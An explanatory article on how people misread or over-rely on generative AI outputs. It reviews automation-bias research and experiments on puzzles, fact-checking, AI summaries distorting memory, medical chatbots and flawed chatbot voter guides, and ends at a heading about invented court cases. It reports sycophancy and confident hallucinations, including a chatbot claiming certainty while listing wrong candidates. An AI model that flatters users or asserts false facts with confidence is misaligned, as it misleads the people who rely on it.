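# Trust problems in generative AI features when people misread or misuse the outputs

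## What does it mean to misread or misuse an AI output?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have added generative AI to existing products. Search engines show a written answer above the links, email programs offer summaries of long threads, and some shops have replaced their help page with a chatbot. A *feature* is a part of a product that shows or acts on what a generative model produces. An *output* is whatever the feature produces for a person, such as an answer, a summary, a draft or a report of work done. Some features are *agents*, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser.

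People can misread or misuse an output even when the software works as intended. Suppose a clinic's software summarises a patient's records, and the summary doesn't mention allergies. A nurse who concludes that the patient has no allergies has *misread* the output by taking it as proof of something it does not prove, since staff may never have asked the patient about allergies. A nurse who chooses a drug from the summary alone has *misused* it, because that choice needs further checking. Misuse in this sense does not imply bad intent.

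### How a model writes, and what the feature adds

Most text features run on a large language model. The model takes the text so far, including the user's question and any documents the product has attached, and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice often involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different days. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, points out that this variation makes answers harder to check.

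This loop has no step that checks a sentence against the facts unless developers add one. The same process can produce "You have 30 days to return an item" and "You have 14 days to return an item" in the same assured tone, though only one matches the shop's policy. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that hallucinations come in the same fluent and often confident language as accurate statements, so the wording does little to help readers tell them apart. Training can make this worse because developers adjust models towards answers that human raters like, and raters often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct. This process can also strengthen *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or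 flatter the user even when the user is wrong.

Such answers lack *calibration*, a match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated source gives answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are right.

The model's output is only part of what a person sees on the screen. The 14-day sentence could appear in a staff tool under the label "draft, check before sending", or on the shop's own help page under its logo. A customer has good reason to treat the second as the shop's policy. The product team chooses the wording around the output, its placement, the branding and the default settings, which are all part of the feature. The team can also add a *forcing function*, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting an output. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the influences on reliance into those of the model, those of the system's design and those of the user,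 such as limited time or experience. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, written for product teams, says that people typically accept faulty outputs because the system's design makes errors hard to spot.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for these failures predates generative AI and comes from research on cockpits, alarms and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse*, and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. They used a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. Abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so they attributed part of the operator's error to the people who built and installed the system.

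Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, asked what lies behind these behaviours. *Trust* is a person's belief that an output or a feature is dependable. Lee and See define it a little more narrowly, as an attitude, based on beliefs, that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is what the person does with the output, whether accepting it, acting on it or passing it on. Reliance also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an employee with forty emails to answer before lunch may send the AI's drafts unread while thinking poorly of them.

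A person's disposition to trust is also a poor predictor of whether they will miss errors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high for complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7 percent. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice. A survey in which users report that they trust a feature therefore does not establish whether they rely on it when they should, which matters more.

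Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes how much the person trusts the system. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. For example, a meeting assistant might record attendance almost perfectly but often get wrong who agreed to do what. A user who trusts both records equally, at a level that is about right on average, will trust the record of commitments too much.

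### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine even when evidence against it is within reach. Overtrust does not fully explain it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration, a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75 percent of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional one. Following a wrong prompt is an error of *commission*, while an error of *omission* occurs when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning and they assumed nothing was wrong.

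Automation bias has two explanations, which point to different remedies. One is that people save effort by using the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. The other is that they think the machine's judgment is better than their own. Experiments that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss suggest that the balance depends on how hard the evidence is to get. When all the relevant information was in plain view, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance. When people had to search for the information, attention and effort mattered more. Jovchevski and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between weak automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. Someone who never opens the source beneath an AI summary shows the weak form. Making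 the source easier to open might help that person, but it would do little for a reader who has opened it, noticed the conflict and still followed the summary.

The best measurements come from medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent. Participants also missed 28.7 percent more errors when the system failed to raise an alert than when they had no alert system. Experience helps only somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among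 very experienced ones. The test was harsh, because ten correct suggestions first built up the system's credibility and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

None of those systems wrote prose. A trial of one that does, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases and optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice had planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Because the comparison group had good advice, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of useful help, and the trial cannot show how either group would have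 done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent prose makes automation bias worse than a bare alert does, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Counting what people accept

Researchers usually classify reliance by whether an output was right and whether the person accepted it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring a right one. For example, if a support tool gives a user 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, appropriate reliance would mean accepting the 90 and rejecting the 10.

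| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 88 (appropriate) | 2 (underreliance) | 90 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 8 (overreliance) | 2 (appropriate) | 10 |
| **Total** | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers the user accepted, which is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers the user rejected, which is 2 out of 90, or 2.2 percent. The team's dashboard records only clicks and shows 96 percent acceptance.

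That acceptance rate looks like success, but it doesn't show how well the user judged the answers. The user made the right call 90 times (88 acceptances and 2 rejections), the same score as someone who accepts all 100 answers without reading them. A user who caught every error and accepted every right answer would lower the rate to 90 percent, which a team trying to raise acceptance would count as a decline. If a better model got 99 of 100 answers right, fewer errors would get through, but the user might be no better at catching the one that remained, and Microsoft warns product teams that rare mistakes can be harder to detect.

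Filling in the table requires knowing which answers were right, and the dashboard doesn't show that. The table also doesn't show whether a user who accepted a right answer judged it well or already thought the same. Raees and Papangelis explain that experimenters can tell these cases apart only if they record the person's own answer before showing the AI's.

There is also a dispute about whether to judge reliance by its outcome. Passi and colleagues relay a thought experiment in which a person is right 60 percent of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. An unsure person who defers to the AI is surely acting sensibly, yet the table classes this as overreliance if the AI happens to be wrong. The alternative is to judge the strategy by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person on this kind of task. Misuse differs from overreliance in a similar way,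 since it depends on how the person used the output rather than on whether the output was wrong. A lawyer who files an AI-drafted citation without checking it has misused the output even if the case exists, though this isn't overreliance. If the lawyer checks with reasonable care but misses a buried error, that is overreliance but not misuse.

The table fits open-ended text even less well, because it only works if an output is wholly right or wholly wrong and somebody can tell which. Suppose a twelve-sentence summary of a contract has eleven accurate sentences and one that gives the wrong deadline, and it leaves out a penalty clause. A manager copies four of the accurate sentences into an email, ignores the rest and never learns of the penalty. If we score the summary as a whole, it was wrong and the manager accepted part of it. Scoring each sentence separately would show no mistakes by the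 manager, because the missing clause isn't there to be accepted or rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people can rely on a single word, a sentence or the general direction of a text, and may adopt an argument while declining the recommendation it supports. They propose judging instead whether the person reached the goal and whether relying on the model helped.

Drafting is harder still. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) finds that student writing involves no separate recommendation to accept or reject. The student and the software produce a text together over many rounds, and nothing marks it as correct. The two rates remain useful when the core of an answer can be checked, such as a date, a dose or a refund rule. Elsewhere they are more useful for thinking about the problem than for measuring it.

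### Giving up on a useful feature

People can also trust a system too little. Parasuraman and Riley described false alarms as the common cause of disuse. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault but also goes off in 1 percent of healthy cases will sound about eleven times per 1,000 cases, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Operators who learn from this experience to ignore the alarm will miss the real fault. Other operators reject systems that work. Lee and See mention paper mills where some workers lost much of the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

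People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may discount its advice even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment, a pattern called *algorithm aversion* that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss. With AI features, the same person can go from overreliance to underreliance. Passi and colleagues describe how users form a picture of a system early, and how a mistaken picture can erode their trust over time and lead them to abandon the product. In the invented support tool, a user who quits after being misled has an overreliance rate of zero and an underreliance rate of 100 percent, because they avoid all 10 wrong answers but also miss all 90 right ones. A user with no other help may lose a lot by leaving, while one who can quickly find the right answer in a manual loses little.

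Research has paid less attention to this side. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

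## How do people read AI answers and decide whether to trust them?

Most features leave people free to accept an AI answer, check it or ignore it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this choice in three experiments. Most of their 1,372 participants could consult a chatbot while solving seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. A typical puzzle of this kind asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the right answer is five, because each machine makes one part in five minutes.

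In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which was built into the page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the right answers and 79.8 percent of the wrong ones.

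The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without help. A comparison with people who worked alone is fairer. They solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while people with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot therefore lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points. Across both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot averaged about 51 percent, slightly better than those working alone, even though it was wrong half the time. They also had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had set it up to give wrong answers.

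Their confidence is harder to justify. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to aid their own reasoning. This is an interpretation, since the experiments recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought.

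### Time limits and rewards

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice once they had opened the chat (72.3 percent with the limit, 74.6 percent without).

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

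| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bottom row is less encouraging than the rejection rate. Motivated people did better in every condition, but their solve rate was still about 19 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked without it. The gap in the unrewarded group was about 12 points. Both estimates are rough because each person in the third experiment attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they don't suggest that motivation made wrong answers less harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Few products could offer the same feedback, because a product that could detect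 its wrong answers wouldn't need to show them.

### Who checks an answer

People can check the answer to a puzzle by reasoning, but they usually need another source to check a factual answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each question already had a chatbot's answer with links beside it, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

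Checking was mostly a habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor the particular question measurably affected whether people opened a website. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. People opened websites somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, which was the only sign of selective checking.

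In their written comments, 115 participants said they checked answers under certain conditions, often because an answer sounded wrong. Yet only 54 opened ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. A product team that interviewed its users would probably hear about careful, case-by-case judgment, and might conclude that users scrutinize wrong answers more than right ones.

Yazan and colleagues found that trust predicted checking, and they call it "prior" trust, but they measured it after the task. Someone who had caught three of the chatbot's errors might have reported low trust because of them. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong advice, but they too asked about trust only after the puzzles. Both results fit the idea that trusting people check less, but neither shows whether the trust came before the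 behavior.

Checking ordinary websites did not reliably help either, since the number a person visited did not predict whether they answered correctly. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people start from the chatbot's answer and treat one page that agrees with it as confirmation. Another possible explanation is that the researchers picked the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched was likely to find support for it. Checking a shop's refund period on its official policy page would be easier.

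People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, so Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting a second AI source. The evidence for that advice is thin, because the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who use several tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

Distrust also slightly lowered people's accuracy, averaged over all the questions. People who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

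### A friendly tone

Readers also respond to how an answer sounds. Length, confident wording and citations can all matter, and Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warmth. They showed half of their participants a friendlier version of the same answers, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with it. For example, if half of readers would accept a wrong answer in neutral wording, doubling the odds means two thirds would accept the friendly version.

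However, warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. The two results are compatible because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth increased agreement with right answers almost as much, though that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than specifically more vulnerable to its errors. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided what to trust.

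In that experiment, only the wording changed and the facts stayed the same. When companies train a model to be warm, the facts in its answers can change too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth made models less reliable and more sycophantic. This happened even though their instructions for rewriting answers with empathy, reassurance and validation of feelings also said to keep every factual detail the same. A team that gives its assistant a friendlier personality may therefore get more wrong answers, in a tone that makes readers more inclined to accept them. Each experiment tested only one of these two effects, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

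### Influence that readers don't notice

People can be sceptical of an output and still follow it. *First Impressions* (2026) examined AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. Participants said they valued the reviews more and that they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they reported, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. Making such readers more suspicious of AI might do little, because they are already suspicious and don't realise the summary has shaped their view.

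Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research at the University of California, San Diego, in which people who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for people who read the original reviews. These figures alone do not show which group judged the products better. A summary might omit complaints that should have put a buyer off, or it might omit only a few unrepresentative ones.

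### When a summary changes what people remember

A shopper who doubts a summary can go back to the reviews, but someone reading a summary of an event they witnessed often has only their memory to compare it with. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested how well that comparison works. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers first checked the quality of the summaries, using two nearly identical 25-second animations of a traffic accident. A red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for factual, neutral summaries, and 19 of the 20 they collected did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

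The summaries omitted more than the collision, leaving out 51.6 percent of the central events on average, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). The audit used only two clips of one accident, so it can't establish an error rate for video summaries in general. But it shows that two widely used products could miss the main event in a very short, simple video.

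In the experiment, 331 people watched an animation in which a red car approached a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turned and hit a pedestrian. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that either was accurate or contained wrong details. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that a person had, then tested everyone's memory of the video.

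People who read an accurate summary got 83.6 percent of the key details right, compared with 44.8 percent for those who read a misleading one. Believing that an AI had written the summary did not protect readers from being misled, and neither did low trust in AI or familiarity with it. In the experiments on puzzles and factual questions, by contrast, less trusting people followed fewer wrong answers.

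The 39-point gap probably reflects both harm from the misleading summaries and some benefit from the accurate ones, which could refresh a fading memory. It is also hard to tell from a memory test whether the text changed what people remembered or whether they remembered little and deferred to what they had read. The study's experiment planted wrong details, whereas the most striking fault in its audit was an omission, so the study does not show that leaving the collision out of a summary would make a witness forget it.

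Even with those reservations, the result weakens a common defence of AI summaries, that a person will read and correct them. Suppose an employee attends a meeting where the team agrees to deliver on the 20th, and the AI summary she reads the next day gives the 12th. She can catch the error if she checks a recording or notes she took at the time. If she relies on memory, reading the summary may already have changed what she remembers. She may then approve it in good faith, and her colleagues will take her approval as independent confirmation of the date. A reviewer who missed the meeting is in an even worse position, because she has no memory that could conflict with the summary.

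Police reports raise the same problem, since some officers now edit drafts that software has written from body-camera audio. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI-generated report affected the memory of 432 people who had first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. According to the group's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in such a report distorted people's memory and perception of the incident. Two safeguards, including one that had people actively review the report, only partly protected them.

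### What people learn from an error

When people notice an AI error, they have to work out what else the system might get wrong. With a human colleague, they can judge by difficulty, since someone who can draw a complicated flowchart can surely draw three boxes in a row. This reasoning is less reliable with AI systems, which can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones that people find hard. Researchers call this uneven pattern the *jagged frontier*.

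Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to this pattern. They showed 577 US adults ten requests for diagrams and an AI tool's output for each. Participants saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best to bid exactly what they think a chance to use the tool is worth.

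More errors led to lower bids, as expected, with averages of 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The drop is small for such a large difference in performance. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about average winnings would bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. By that standard, people undervalued the good tool considerably and the poor one only a little. Some of the shortfall may reflect dislike of gambling, or bidders' doubts about the instructions they had to write for the new diagrams. Still, the narrow range of bids looks like what Lee and See called poor resolution, in which trust changes little when capability changes.

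Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. The average bids were 23 cents after simple failures and 25 cents after complex ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But failures on simple diagrams did more to lower people's general view of how useful AI would be to them. Two earlier experiments they cite also found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy. Perhaps an easy error lowers people's opinion of a tool without making them much less willing to use it.

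The setting may also have weakened the effect. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of failures if they can see it clearly, as they do with a calculator that is excellent at arithmetic but can't do anything else. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, learned which ones had failed and got a summary at the end. Someone using a writing assistant at work sees successes and failures in no particular order and learns only about the errors they catch. Shaw and Nave's first experiment was closer to that situation, and a run of wrong answers did not noticeably reduce people's confidence.

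Participants in these experiments had little at stake. They solved puzzles in a university laboratory or answered questions online, usually for small rewards. Yazan and colleagues also lost many people who did not want to install tracking software, so those who stayed may not be typical. A nurse or an accountant has stronger reasons to check an answer, but also has deadlines and other work to do.

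Another difficulty is that models keep improving. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o and Yazan and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and newer models have overtaken both. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a collection of chatbot failures, but current models could already answer most of them, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves. Both teams then made the chatbot give wrong answers about half the time. Even the best tool in the diagram experiment failed once in ten attempts. We can therefore learn little from these results about how often people would catch a wrong answer after a hundred right ones.

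## What do people do with AI outputs that product teams did not plan for?

The experiments on puzzles and factual questions began with a complete question and ended when the participant gave an answer. At home and at work, people write their own questions and decide what to do with the result. They may leave out a fact that would have changed the answer, ask for something the feature does badly, or paste the text into a document that someone else will assume has been checked. A team that tests its feature only on well-formed questions won't see these problems.

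### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

By 2024 about one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to survey research cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The paper's own experiment tested whether such consultations help.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right response, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups had to use a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally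 use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a response and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group did.

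Using a chatbot made no measurable difference to how well people chose what to do. The models alone picked the right response in 56.3 percent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Choosing the right response probably matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind still sees a doctor.

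### Where the right answer got lost

The correct information disappeared in stages.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

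Part of the first drop came from users leaving out information the chatbot needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

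In a scenario describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency because the messages were so alike, but the model may have been right to treat that detail as important. If so, its mistake was failing to ask the first person whether the headache had come on suddenly.

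The models also made errors of their own. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, though they had little to do with the problem. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The second drop happened after the right condition had come up in the conversation. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so participants' own judgment added little.

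Many participants left out a right answer that the chatbot had shown them, which is underreliance, and some of them also accepted a wrong suggestion from the same conversation, which is overreliance. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped them choose. They needed the chatbot to rank the possibilities or explain how to tell them apart.

Several participants asked the chatbot narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful its replies could be. One seems to have withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Another explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and steered it back, so people without medical training can sometimes correct these errors.

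The usual tests would have missed most of this. The models typically passed when Bean and colleagues gave them medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20 percent. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing with real users before release.

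The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants. The models received text written by doctors, with the symptoms and medical history set out in order, which patients' messages don't resemble. The participants were also not ill and were paid £2.25 for the task. A person in pain knows exactly where it hurts and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The comparison with the control group avoids most of these problems because both groups read the same scenarios for the same pay.

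### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether people using them would do better too.

Some evidence suggests that newer models are more cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots recognised emergencies well and tended to overstate urgency, whereas people in the 2024 experiment understated it. However, a language model wrote the patients' messages from structured case descriptions, so the study can't show what a worried person would leave out or whether they would follow the advice.

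The user's own knowledge seems to make a large difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those who could not. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits those findings. The two experiments used different cases and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training, but they show that a language model can improve people's diagnoses under some conditions.

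A chatbot could also ask the questions itself, as a doctor would. Some symptom checkers already do this with a fixed questionnaire, and others do it through conversation. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) at the triage company Infermedica say in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* that it is unclear how this choice affects the information a system collects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a conversational system in a primary care clinic. Better questions should reduce the information lost at the start of a conversation, but they would do less for people who had already seen the right condition and did not choose it.

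The product made these mistakes easy. An empty text box doesn't show people that the timing of a headache matters, and an immediate reply to a vague message makes the message seem good enough. We can't reasonably expect the public to know better, so whoever designs the conversation is mostly responsible for getting the missing facts.

### Asking how to vote

A feature can also fail when the question is complete. Before the US midterm elections, Schaul and Duncan (2026) of *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and reported the results in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Some of the more than 3,000 guides they analysed included a Senate race in a state that had none that year. For an address in Wyoming, Anthropic's Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm", then listed two candidates for state offices as Senate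 candidates.

Questions about races and candidates look easy because the information is public and changes slowly. A voter has no obvious reason to expect that a chatbot that can draft an essay on electoral law will invent a Senate race. Strictly speaking, a voter who acts on the answer without checking it has misused the output. But the voter would need to know that this topic needs checking, and the chatbot answers in the same way whether or not it is reliable on a topic.

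The chatbots often failed to identify the voter's congressional district, which determines the candidates they can choose from for the House of Representatives. They named no district in 48 percent of the guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, or in about 11 percent of all guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually didn't name a district. Leaving the district out is safer than guessing, but a voter who isn't told it is missing may think the guide is complete.

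OpenAI and Anthropic had expected election questions, and both had announced partnerships with Democracy Works to supply official voting information, but these did not prevent significant errors. Placing an address in the right district requires an official map or a lookup tool, and a chatbot without one relies on whatever web pages it finds. For one address in Georgia, ChatGPT repeated an error from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and he corrected the page.

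Most of the chatbots told people that the guide might be wrong or directed them to a state website, but often only after hundreds of words of confident detail. A reader who had already found the names they wanted might never reach that advice. ChatGPT and Claude also placed a separate link to a trusted partner site below many election answers.

After the *Post* contacted the companies, Amazon said it had found the cause of its errors and paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them and shows its sources so people can judge them. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data, Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and Anthropic pointed to its safeguards and partnership. Amazon's pause was the clearest remedy because it stopped Alexa from giving voters unreliable guides.

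Sending people to an official source would often be enough, but the chatbots did not do so consistently. In *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on common voter questions and found that the answers had improved but still directed people to authoritative election information less than half the time. From about 2 February 2026, Google replaced some of its written answers with lists of links, but it did not consistently recommend the official state sites.

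When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the reasons in its answer included accuracy and making AI search more profitable. That answer is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model doesn't normally have information about why its maker changed a product. Asking a chatbot about itself is another use that seems sensible but often produces unreliable answers.

Both studies graded answers and did not measure how many people prepared to vote in the wrong race. Estimates of how many people ask such questions vary. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research group ISD, says recent surveys show that only a small proportion of voters knowingly do so. The word "knowingly" may explain part of the gap, because someone who reads an AI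 answer above search results may not think of it as using a chatbot.

### Invented cases in court

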